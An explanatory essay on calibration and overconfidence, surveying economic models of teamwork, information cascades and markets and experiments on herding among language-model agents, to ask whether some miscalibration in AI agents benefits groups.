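# Does some miscalibration in AI agents serve the collective good?

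## What calibration is, and when a false belief could help a group

Calibration is how closely the probabilities an agent states match how often it is right. If a calibrated person or AI system makes a hundred claims at 70% confidence, about seventy of them are true. Psychologists, weather forecasters and AI developers all measure calibration, and they mostly treat miscalibration as a fault to correct. Current AI agents are markedly miscalibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, reports agents that succeed 22% of the time but estimate their chance of success at 77%. In the tests in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), extra reasoning did almost nothing to reduce such overestimates.

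Some work in economics, evolutionary theory and multi-agent learning, however, describes groups that do better when some members are overconfident, or when members think only a step or two ahead. The overconfident members themselves may well end up worse off. Whether an error helps the group, and whether the group could get the same benefit without anyone believing something false, depends on the kind of error and on what the members would have done without it.

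### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an agent says 80% before each of ten tasks and gets six right, each success adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the total and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. The agent would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24 if it had said 60% each time.

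The best constant answer here is 60%. If an agent states q on tasks that succeed with probability p, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent's answer doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, meaning that a forecaster can't improve its expected score by stating anything other than its honest estimate. So any benefit from a false probability must come from something other than the accuracy of the agent's own forecasts.

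Being calibrated is also different from being informative. An agent that always states the base rate, the overall share of tasks that succeed, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which tasks will fail. Forecasters say that such an agent lacks sharpness, the tendency to predict extreme values. The Australian weather research body CAWCR gives the example of a forecast that always repeats the climate average. If twelve of twenty tasks succeed, always saying 60% scores 0.24, as before. A better-informed agent says 90% on ten of the tasks, of which nine succeed, and 30% on the other ten, of which three succeed. It is just as calibrated but gets a better score of 0.15.

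A third agent sorts the tasks in the same way but says 99% where it should say 90%, and 50% where it should say 30%. It is overconfident on both halves, yet its score of about 0.17 beats that of the calibrated agent that knows only the base rate. Anyone who learned its habits could also correct its numbers and recover everything it knows. A miscalibrated agent can therefore be worth more to a group than a calibrated one because it knows more. This doesn't justify miscalibration, since the same agent would be worth at least as much with its numbers corrected.

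Poor calibration also doesn't prove poor reasoning. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst describes an urn that holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a single coin and tosses it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but either all ten tosses or none of them will land heads, so a rational observer is certain to be miscalibrated. All ten claims depend on one draw, and when a calibration test uses few or closely related claims, its result depends partly on luck. Dorst also discusses a quiz in which 200 people guessed which of two American cities was larger. They were 75% confident on average but right only 45% of the time. He argues that before calling them irrational, a researcher should work out how miscalibrated a rational person would have been on the same questions. For a group, though, the size of an error often matters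 more than its origin, since a trader misled by an outdated report moves the price as much as one misled by vanity.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has made the error Moore and Healy call overplacement. The third error, overprecision, is excessive certainty. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

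Two of these errors, overestimating one's own score and overplacing oneself relative to others, often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe that they did worse than others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant put the chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6%. On easy tasks people underestimate their scores but believe that they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others stays closer. If everybody gets nine out of ten on a quiz, someone who expected five might guess eight for herself and seven for the rest. She would then underestimate her score and overplace herself even if she weren't vain.

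The most popular test of overconfidence doesn't separate all of these errors. If an agent says it is 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, it has overestimated its performance and been too certain of its knowledge, and the same gap is evidence of both. The distinction matters because the supposed benefits depend on different errors. A person who overestimates her ability may work harder on a joint project. Overplacement can draw someone into a contest against stronger rivals. An agent that follows its own evidence when everyone before it chose otherwise is usually overprecise about that evidence.

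### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Suppose a researcher spends a year on a project that has a one in ten chance of working. She may be overconfident and think the odds are even. She may know the odds and go ahead because she enjoys a gamble, which is risk-taking, or because success would be worth so much to other people, which is altruism. She may not have had time to compare the project with its alternatives. Economists call this bounded rationality, a limit on memory, computation or depth of reasoning that need not involve any false probability. Or she may expect to fail but want to find out whether the approach is worth anything, which is deliberate exploration. An observer sees the same year of work in every case, so to tell the cases apart, the observer has to learn what odds she would give the project.

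Exploration is perhaps the easiest to mistake for optimism, but an agent can try an option to learn about it without overestimating its reward. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, studied agents who arrive one after another and choose among options whose average reward nobody knows. Each agent sees how earlier choices turned out and takes whatever looks best for itself. If the better of two options happens to do badly in its first few trials, later agents may never return to it, and the group can settle permanently on the worse one. Banihashem and colleagues proved that such failures occur under a wide range of short-sighted behaviour. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews these results and notes that modest optimism does not prevent the failures. It also describes earlier work on incentives that get self-interested agents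 to explore.

### How one error can offset another

The agents in that example fail because whoever tries the doubtful option bears any loss, while everyone who comes later shares what it learns. Economists call the effect on the others an externality, meaning a harm or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others and that a self-interested agent ignores. A calibrated, self-interested agent stops searching when it expects no further net gain for itself. If others share the benefit, it stops too early for the group. For the same reason, it may reveal too little of what it knows or contribute too little to a common task. If it overestimates its own gain from such an action, it will do more, which moves it toward the amount that is best for everyone.

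A small model of teamwork makes the argument exact. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) consider two people who split their revenue equally, while each bears the cost of his own effort. A more able person produces more with each unit of effort. In a simplified version, a worker of ability a who puts in effort e bears a cost of e and brings in a × √e for himself and the same amount for his teammate. Suppose his true ability is 10. He chooses the effort that would be best for himself if his belief about a were correct, which is the square of half his believed ability.

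| Believed ability | Effort | Own payoff | Teammate's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25 | 43.75 |
| 10 (true) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 225 | −75 | 150 | 75 |
| 40 | 400 | −200 | 200 | 0 |

A worker who believes himself twice as able as he is puts in the effort that maximises the team's total payoff, but he gives up his whole payoff and his teammate gets the gain. If he believes himself three times as able as he is, the team does no better than it would with an accurate belief, and beyond that it does worse. If he underestimates his ability, both workers are worse off.

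The teammate's gain is largest relative to the worker's loss when the error is small. If the worker believes his ability to be 11, he loses 0.25 and his teammate gains 5. The worker loses little because, near the level of effort that is best for him, the benefit he gets from a little more effort roughly equals the burden of making it. That extra effort still helps his teammate. This is why it is much easier to defend the claim that a little overconfidence helps a group than the claim that a lot of it does.

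Whether a false belief helps a group depends on its externality, meaning its effect on people other than the believer. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) models a case without one. A person decides how much to invest in a project that pays off if an answer is correct. The true chance of that is p, but he believes it is p + b. Because he overestimates the return, he keeps investing after the true return has fallen below the cost. Any increase in b makes him poorer and benefits no one else.

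In the same analysis, a rise in the true chance p can also leave the overconfident person worse off, because he invests still more, and if his effort responds strongly enough, the extra waste exceeds the gain. This is an instance of the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. The theory holds that when a situation has two or more defects, removing one need not improve matters, and adding another may. Overconfidence that offsets an ignored externality is an example of a defect that helps. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* compares the theory's use to filling imaginary boxes, a criticism that the historian J. H. Clapham made in 1922 of other categories of economic theory. The criticism has some force here, because anyone can say that an unspecified bias might offset an unspecified externality, but one would have to know the size of both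 to recommend the bias.

Even then, the bias may not correct everything that needs correcting. *The social value of overreaction to information* (Bizzarri and d'Arienzo, 2024) models a market in which each trader has a private signal, evidence about an asset's value that others can learn only from what the trader does. Trading on a signal makes the price more informative for everybody, but it also changes how the price moves with the asset's value, which affects the terms on which others trade. Traders ignore both this benefit and this cost. They also overreact, revising their estimates in the right direction but too far, which differs from overprecision. A small amount of overreaction raises total welfare if the ignored benefit outweighs the ignored cost, and lowers it otherwise. A large amount always does harm. The traders overreact to the public price as well as to their own signals, so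 unless the market was already efficient, no degree of overreaction can make both responses efficient.

There are more direct remedies than a false belief. If traders in this market have accurate beliefs, a tax or subsidy that grows with the square of the amount traded can make them use their private signals to the efficient degree. In the teamwork example, a calibrated worker would choose an effort of 100 if he received a bonus equal to his teammate's gain, or if he simply wanted to maximise the team's total. Such remedies are substitutes, meaning rules, roles, payments or shared goals that produce the useful behaviour without the false belief. A bonus also applies only to the task that needs it, whereas a worker who thinks he is twice as able as he is keeps that belief in his next job, where he may be working alone.

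Evidence from real teams is weaker than the arithmetic. Bruhin and colleagues put 240 people in pairs on a computer task in which they paid for every click. To shift confidence, they first gave some participants an easy quiz and others a hard one, and a participant's rank in the quiz set his ability in the task. Participants never learned their own rank or ability, but each could see his teammate's true ability and what the teammate believed it to be. On average, people placed themselves 1.2 ranks too high after the easy quiz and about half a rank too low after the hard one. The overconfident group put in 21.1% more effort than the underconfident group; there was no calibrated group. Team revenue was 6.4% higher and individual payoffs 4.0% higher in the overconfident group, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across individuals, a participant's payoff rose with his teammate's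 overconfidence, while his own overconfidence helped him only up to a point. In their full model, a worker can profit from his own bias because his teammate responds by working harder, but the experimenters looked for that response and did not find it.

### Four questions for every case

A claim that miscalibration serves a group needs an answer to each of these questions.

- Which belief is false? "Overconfident" may refer to a person's ability, rank or certainty, and sometimes the agents in a model hold no false belief at all and merely reason to a limited depth.
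- Which collective quantity improves? It may be total payoff, the accuracy of the group's decisions or the amount it produces, and these can part company. In the table, output goes on rising with believed ability long after total payoff has started to fall.
- Who pays? With a believed ability of 20, the deluded worker does.
- Would a substitute do as well? If a bonus or a shared goal brings the same gain, the case for the false belief shrinks to the cost and difficulty of arranging the substitute.

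A group can itself be miscalibrated. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) treats the share of a panel of language models that votes for an answer as the panel's confidence in it. Some diverse panels are right more often than their vote share suggests, but when the models communicate and come to depend on one another, a large majority can be right less often than its share suggests. An agent's accurate confidence can also be a benefit to others in itself. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), training a lone model to be calibrated cut its Brier score on multi-step questions from 0.43 to 0.21 but raised its accuracy only from 50.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy rose much further when a second agent received the confidence report and acted on it. Any gain from a false belief must be weighed against the loss of such reports, unless the agent can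 hold one probability and state another.

An individual's success through overconfidence does not count as a collective good. An agent may win a prize by bluffing, or a trait may spread because its bearers leave more offspring, entirely at the expense of others. Overconfidence can also help the group at the individual's expense. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) models overconfident people who ignore the herd and so reveal private information that the group can use, but who fail more often than those who follow the herd. The best number of overconfident people for the group depends on how the value of that information compares with the rate at which they fail.

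## Overconfident decision-makers who interrupt an information cascade

An information cascade is a sequence of decisions in which each agent rationally ignores its private signal and copies its predecessors. Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the mechanism in 1992. Cascades offer perhaps the clearest case for overconfidence in a group, because the group wastes most of what its members know even though each member decides sensibly given what he can see. Someone who trusts his own evidence too much can reduce this waste by acting on that evidence instead of copying.

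### The binary model

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain the mechanism with a model in which agents decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new technology. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each agent has a private signal, which in the version worked out here is right 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's. Agents see their predecessors' choices but not the signals behind them, and each cares only about whether its own choice is right.

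Ann goes first and follows her signal, because she has nothing else to go on. Bob goes second and can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he does as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Carol goes third. If Ann and Bob both adopted, she knows that Ann had a good signal and that Bob probably did too. Adopting is then the better bet even if Carol's own signal is bad, so she adopts regardless. Dan, who goes fourth, therefore learns nothing from Carol's choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob chose differently, Carol concludes that their signals cancelled out and follows her own, as Ann did.

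Suppose adopting is the right choice. Ann adopts with probability 0.7. When she does, Bob also adopts if his signal is good (probability 0.7), or if it is bad and the coin lands on adopting (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The chance that both adopt is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. By the same reasoning, the chance that both reject is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the next two agents start again. Eventually a pair agrees, and everyone after them copies their choice. The group settles on the right choice with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%.

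Someone who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching others adds only five percentage points. If agents could see earlier signals as well as choices, the twelfth agent could follow the majority of eleven signals, which is right 92% of the time, and accuracy would approach 100% as the line grew. In the cascade, agents still receive these signals but don't reveal them. Carol does what is best for her, but her choice hides her signal from everyone behind her, which is an externality of the kind described in the previous section.

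A cascade rests on so little evidence that making one contrary signal public is enough to get the next agent to consult his own. Giving the first agent slightly better information can also make the group less accurate. If Ann goes first with a signal that is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70% accurate, Bob and everyone after him copy her even when their own signals disagree. The group then ends up right 71% of the time, instead of the 75% it would reach if Ann's signal were also 70% accurate.

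### Bob's coin

The effect is the opposite when the second agent wrongly believes he has a tiny advantage. Suppose that Bob is overprecise and thinks his signal is 71% accurate when it is really 70% accurate, and that the others know the truth. When his signal disagrees with Ann's choice, he now follows his signal instead of tossing a coin. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the first two choices then reveal both signals, which improves every decision from Carol's onwards. Bob no longer copies Ann against his own signal, so he never pushes Carol into a cascade that the evidence does not support.

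If everyone in Bob's position behaves this way, two agents agree on the right choice with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and on the wrong one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The group therefore settles on the right choice with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%. Even if only Bob does this and later agents in his position toss coins, the probability is about 81%.

When Bob's signal disagrees with Ann's, each option is equally likely to be right, so following his own signal doesn't lower his accuracy. His overall chance of being right is 70% whether he follows his signal, copies Ann or tosses a coin. A perfectly calibrated Bob could therefore break ties with the rule "when in doubt, follow your own signal", which some versions of the model assume. This rule would give the group the first nine percentage points that slight overconfidence brings, without any false belief or reward.

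### Overconfidence that outlasts a tie

An agent needs a larger error to go against a majority that is probably right than to break a tie. Suppose that all agents overestimate the accuracy of their own signals, but know that other people's are 70% accurate and that everyone acts on his own signal until one option is far enough ahead. If one option leads by k choices, the odds in its favour are (7/3)^k to 1. An agent who thinks his signal is 90% accurate gives it odds of 9 to 1. He therefore follows his signal against a lead of two, which gives odds of only 5.4 to 1, but copies the majority when the lead reaches three, which gives odds of 12.7 to 1.

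| Accuracy each agent ascribes to its own signal | Lead at which copying starts | Chance that the majority is then right | Right choices in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 2 | 84.5% | 84.0 |
| 90% | 3 | 92.7% | 91.2 |
| 95% | 4 | 96.7% | 94.2 |
| 98% | 5 | 98.6% | 95.1 |
| 99.9% | 9 | over 99.9% | 93.2 |
| 100% | never | – | 70.0 |

Calibrated agents in the first row already follow their own signals in a tie, so slight overconfidence changes nothing. Agents who thought their 70% signals were 80% accurate would act the same way. The group gains more only when its members are overconfident enough to wait for a lead of three, and a group of 100 does best when each member believes a 70% signal is 98% accurate. In the previous section's teamwork example, by contrast, a small error produced most of the benefit. Complete certainty leaves the group here worse off than if its members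 were calibrated.

The best amount of overconfidence also depends on how many people stand to benefit. With 1,000 agents, it is best if copying starts only when the majority is eight ahead. About 20 agents then act on their own signals first, and on average about seven of the 1,000 choose wrongly, compared with about 155 if they are calibrated and follow their signals in a tie. Early stubbornness in a large group can thus do a great deal of good for those who choose later, but an agent who follows his own signal when the majority is four ahead is right only 70% of the time, when he could be right 97% of the time by copying.

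A calibrated agent could also wait for a lead of five, as an overconfident one does. But this rule, unlike the one about ties, goes against his own interest, so he needs another reason to follow it, such as a payment or a concern for the group.

### Thinking too little of others

The same stubbornness can come from underrating other agents' signals. An agent may know that its own signal is 70% accurate but think that its predecessors' signals are only 55% accurate. If it assumes that they all followed those signals, it too waits for a lead of five before copying. It overrates itself relative to others, which Moore and Healy call overplacement, but it judges its own evidence correctly. An observer who saw only its choices could not tell whether it was wrong about its own signal or about the others'.

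*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) analyses this error under the name condescension. Its agents also choose in turn, but their signals vary in strength, with no limit on how strong a signal can be. Calibrated agents then always settle on the right choice, because someone eventually has evidence strong enough to overturn a wrong majority. But this can take so long that the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. The paper calls learning efficient if that number is finite.

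Whether it is finite depends on an exponent, α, that measures how rare very strong signals are. When q is small, the chance that a signal leaves an agent assigning a probability below q to one of the two possibilities is roughly proportional to q^α. If α is 2, signals that leave less than 1% doubt are about a hundred times rarer than signals that leave less than 10% doubt, and if α is 1, they are about ten times rarer. Calibrated agents learn efficiently only if α is below 1.

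Arieli and colleagues proved that condescending agents learn efficiently for every value of α if the exponent they assign to others' signals is too high by less than 1. These agents give slightly too little weight to earlier choices, so their own choices reveal more about their signals, and wrong majorities end sooner. If the exponent is too high by 1 or more, no majority lasts, even a correct one. If agents instead overrate one another's signals, a wrong majority may last for ever. Each condescending agent does worse than it would with accurate beliefs and the same predecessors, but later agents benefit.

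This result is better than any in the table, where a permanent mistake remains possible at every degree of overconfidence short of complete certainty. But it depends on agents occasionally receiving overwhelming evidence. Where such evidence is common enough, calibrated agents learn efficiently anyway, so overconfidence helps less.

People may already put extra weight on their own information. Arieli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 experiments in which participants gave less weight to other people's choices than would have earned them the most money. They also mention that people can do this without making a mistake. If tastes differ, a predecessor's choice is a poorer guide to what suits the next person, so each person relies more on their own signal and reveals more of it.

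### Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs

Bernardo and Welch set out to explain why overconfidence persists when acting on it informs the group but harms the overconfident person. They call overconfident people "entrepreneurs" and mix them with ordinary members, who weigh the evidence correctly. The argument relies on group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it, even if individuals who have it do worse than others in their group.

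The best share of entrepreneurs depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are and how accurate the signals are. In a larger group, more people benefit from each revealed signal. Entrepreneurs who aren't overconfident enough start copying as soon as everyone else does, so they reveal nothing extra. More accurate signals are more useful to others, but they also make the early majority more likely to be right.

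In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) compare two degrees of overconfidence in Bernardo and Welch's model. Modestly overconfident entrepreneurs still give some weight to what others did, and the chance of a permanent wrong cascade never falls to zero. Extremely overconfident entrepreneurs act on their own signals alone, and only in this case is the group sure to learn the truth eventually. For the same case, Bernardo and Welch's simulations suggested that the best share of entrepreneurs shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

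The argument has a problem as an account of evolution, because within any group, those who copy do better than those who don't. The entrepreneurs' share should therefore fall each generation unless groups with too few of them shrink or disappear fast enough to offset the decline. The designer of a group of AI agents doesn't have this problem and can choose the mix directly. But the designer could also choose how many agents follow their own signals, so there is no obvious need to make any of them overconfident.

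### How few are enough

Peres and colleagues worked out how many such agents a group needs. In their model, the agent in position t has some probability of being a "revealer" that follows its own signal regardless of what the others did. The other agents weigh the evidence correctly and follow their own signals when it is evenly balanced. No one knows which agents are revealers, but everyone knows the probability for each position.

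Revealers end wrong cascades because they dissent more often when the majority is wrong. If signals are 70% accurate, a revealer goes against a wrong majority 70% of the time but against a right one only 30% of the time. Later agents can count the dissenters to infer whether the majority is right. If revealers become rare too quickly, there will be only finitely many of them, and a wrong cascade may continue after the last one. If they stay common, their own mistakes continue forever, and with one revealer in every ten agents, those mistakes would make up 3% of all choices.

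The best compromise is for the agent in position t to be a revealer with a probability proportional to 1/t. The chance that this agent chooses wrongly then falls at the same rate, and no other schedule does better. For signals that are 70% accurate, Peres and colleagues' formula gives a best probability of about 24/t. The first 24 agents should all follow their own signals, but only about one in ten should be revealers around position 240, and one in a hundred around position 2,400. There are then about 110 revealers among the first 1,000 agents and about 170 among the first 10,000. Their number grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so their share of a large group is tiny.

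This is still many more than the 20 or so agents who act on their own signals when 1,000 agents wait for a lead of eight. Peres's revealers appear at random, even when the question is almost settled, and later agents have to guess who they were. But the schedule works without anyone knowing how long the line will be, and the error keeps falling as the line grows.

A revealer also need not be miscalibrated. If it says "I am 70% sure" each time and follows its signal, it is right 70% of the time. The group needs it to neglect public evidence when it chooses. Overconfidence can cause that neglect, but so can an instruction.

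### Thirteen models recommend songs

Whether AI agents need such a correction depends on how readily they copy one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* with 168,480 agents built from 13 language models. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded each one.

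The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It looked at all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing other agents' choices. The rest were split into 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents, where each agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight worlds the titles appeared in random order, and in the other eight the most recommended songs came first.

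Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in these worlds with its share among the agents who had chosen independently. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The average gap was about nine times as large as among the people in the original study when songs were listed in random order, and about four times as large when popular songs came first. The models differed widely. With popular songs first, GPT-5's gap was close to the human one, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as large as the human one.

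Worlds that started out identical also ended up with different favourites. When popular songs were shown first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

People gradually corrected their early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched independent taste more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. When popular songs came first, the correlation between the two rose from 0.575 to 0.660. Among the AI agents, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The agents might still have corrected their mistakes in longer runs.

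More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by divergence and by a composite index of performance on several kinds of task. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.85 with popular songs first and −0.55 with titles in random order, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The weaker correlation narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this to keep declining as models improve, but warn that harder tasks, social pressure or incentives to agree could increase it. Even the most capable models did not reliably correct early mistakes.

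The comparison with people is rough. The people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12 titles, herding declined, though the main patterns remained. The experiment also had no right answer. An agent that wants to recommend songs other people will enjoy has some reason to look at what others recommended, so moving away from independent taste isn't necessarily an error. Still, as in an information cascade, early choices made for little reason decided what hundreds of later agents did.

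### Four models trade on private signals

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, found nearly the opposite. It used four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) to repeat a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, see all earlier trades and the current price, and receive a white or blue signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. They say in advance what they would do on each signal. Buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one counts as following the signal.

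The AI agents followed their signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals followed theirs in 46–51%. The agents traded the same way on both signals in at most 9% of decisions, and in those cases they traded against the trend.

In most of the experiment, the price moved with the trades. If the price already reflects everything that earlier traders revealed, a trader can profit only from his own signal and should always follow it. In an updated version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) also report an experiment in which the price stays at 50. This is nearly the binary model above, with the same signal accuracy and the added option of not trading. A trader should copy the majority once buyers outnumber sellers by two, or sellers outnumber buyers by two. The agents followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although copying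 would have been more profitable in about a third of them.

The agents' explanations show why. In one case with a moving price, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had stayed out, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, which would be correct if the signal were the only evidence. The earlier trades raised those values to 96 and 83, so the agent should have bought either way. It left out the earlier trades, as a revealer does, but did not exaggerate the accuracy of its signal, so its error is closer to bounded rationality than to overconfidence.

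The neglect reduced the agents' profits. When Hansen and Lee told them when copying was best, their average profit rose from 5.1 to 7.8 lire, the experiment's currency, in the version with a fixed price. It rose from 3.8 to 15 lire in the version with a moving price where copying was sometimes profitable. But the neglect helped make prices more accurate. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading in that second version. If all traders followed their own signals, the average gap between price and true value shrank to zero. If all traders maximised their expected profit, the gap closed faster at first, and in the typical run it stayed closed. But in a few runs the traders followed a wrong early signal and the price ended up almost as far from the true value as it could be, so the average gap never disappeared.

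This is the same externality as in the binary model, but in a market. It also shows that an agent can provide the benefit without overestimating the quality of its own evidence.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The tasks differ in which evidence is easiest to use. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a signal of stated accuracy, from which it could calculate an expected value in one line. Working out what the earlier trades implied was much harder. In the song experiment, agents had no signal of known accuracy. Each had to pick four titles out of 48, and the most informative thing next to each title was a count of recommendations. In both cases, the agents may have used whichever evidence was easiest to turn into an answer. The models also differed, which may explain part of the contrast.

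A third experiment had a similar result to the trading study. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents decide in turn whether to buy a car. Each agent first received a private message of known accuracy and saw the earlier decisions. The agents overreacted to messages that contradicted what they already believed and underreacted to messages that confirmed it. They therefore needed a stronger majority than a calibrated agent would before they ignored their own message and copied the others.

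This kind of apparent independence can be fragile. Hansen and Lee replaced the white and blue signals with red for good news and green for bad, reversing the usual associations. In the version where copying sometimes paid, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 97% to 51%, and in a quarter of all decisions, agents bought on bad news or sold on good. Claude 3.5 made these backwards decisions, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

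Neither the song study nor the trading study varied how well calibrated the agents were. The song study can show that some groups of AI agents copy too much for early mistakes to correct themselves, but not that more confident agents would have copied less. The trading study can show that agents who ignore the herd lose money and keep prices accurate, but something other than confidence made them ignore it. To test the claim about overconfidence directly, an experimenter could put agents in the binary model and tell some groups that their signals are more accurate than they really are. Other groups would get the true figure and an instruction to wait for a larger lead. If the table above is a guide, both sets of groups should do equally well, as long as the agents follow the instruction.

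### Ways to keep signals in circulation

Publishing agents' signals is the most direct substitute for overconfidence. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017) shows that the chance of a mistake then falls exponentially with the number of predecessors, much faster than when agents see only one another's choices. People may be unable to explain a hunch or unwilling to share what they know, but AI agents that work for the same organisation can sometimes just attach the evidence to their answers.

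If agents can't share their evidence, some of them can answer before they see what the others said. In the binary model with 100 agents, suppose that the first 19 choose in isolation and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. The majority of the 19 is right 97% of the time, so on average at least 91 of the 100 choose correctly. This is about as good as having every agent believe that its signal is 90% accurate. Peres and colleagues describe earlier work on such "guinea pigs", in which the best number of them also grows with the logarithm of the group's size. The guinea pigs are right less often than they would be if they could see earlier choices. Agents can avoid this loss if they can answer twice. They all answer alone, someone publishes the answers, and everyone then revises. This also guards against the conformity that appears when agents debate, though in debates they exchange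 arguments as well as answers.

Courts have long used speaking order for the same purpose. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. If the most respected judge spoke first, the others might copy him, and the court would benefit from only one opinion. A designer of AI agents could let the weaker models answer first, although this helps less if the later agents are only slightly better informed than the earlier ones.

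Another remedy is to let agents say how sure they are. In the binary model, a cascade forms because agents can only adopt or reject. If they could state any probability, each answer would vary slightly with the agent's signal, later agents could infer the signal from it, and no cascade would start. Accurately reported confidence would therefore prevent cascades better than overconfidence does, but only if the scale is fine enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider agents who can answer only 0, ½ or 1 and are penalized by the square of their error. With a 70% signal, the expected penalty is 0.3 for answering 1 on good news and 0.25 for answering ½. The first agent therefore answers ½ whatever its signal is, which reveals less than a yes or no would.

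Agents that share a goal can also agree on a rule for when to follow their own signals. *A Deterministic Protocol for Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (2018) mentions a simple rule in which the agent in position i reveals its signal with probability 1/i and otherwise makes the best choice it can. The chance that an agent is right then approaches 100% for agents later in the sequence. The paper also constructs a rule that achieves this without randomness. Self-interested agents would not follow such rules unless someone compensated them for the expected loss.

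A central planner can instead leave the agents free to choose and improve what they know. Arghal and colleagues study a planner that can pay to make each agent's private signal more accurate. A planner that wants the agents to choose well spends most when opinion is evenly divided. As a majority forms, it buys just enough accuracy for the next agent to act on its own signal, and it stops only when the majority is very likely to be right. Because it counts the benefit to later agents, it continues longer than it would if it cared only about the current agent. But in their simulations, a planner that wanted the agents to buy regardless of the car's quality made signals less accurate when that served its aim and, if the car was bad, reduced the agents' total welfare by 40–50%.

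All of these measures, like overconfidence, can reveal only information that the agents already have. The models above assume that signals are independent, so a hundred agents hold a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Copies of one language model that read the same documents may hold far fewer. If they share a mistake, it makes little difference whether they copy one another or each insist on their own view. Such a group gains more from including agents with different training or sources than from any change in how much its agents trust themselves. This kind of diversity also matters among researchers.

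## Speculators who trade because each trusts his own signal too much

Calibrated agents waste evidence in an information cascade because they copy one another, and in a market they may have no reason to act on private evidence at all. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and two traders each receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Erin's signal indicates 100 and Frank's indicates 0. If each judges by their own signal alone, Erin values the asset at 70 and Frank values it at 30, so a sale at 50 looks profitable to both.

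But Erin should ask why Frank is willing to sell at 50. If he had good news too, he would want to buy. She can infer from his offer that his signal is bad, and because it is as accurate as hers, the two signals cancel out. Frank can reason the same way about Erin. Both then value the asset at 50, and any fee stops the sale.

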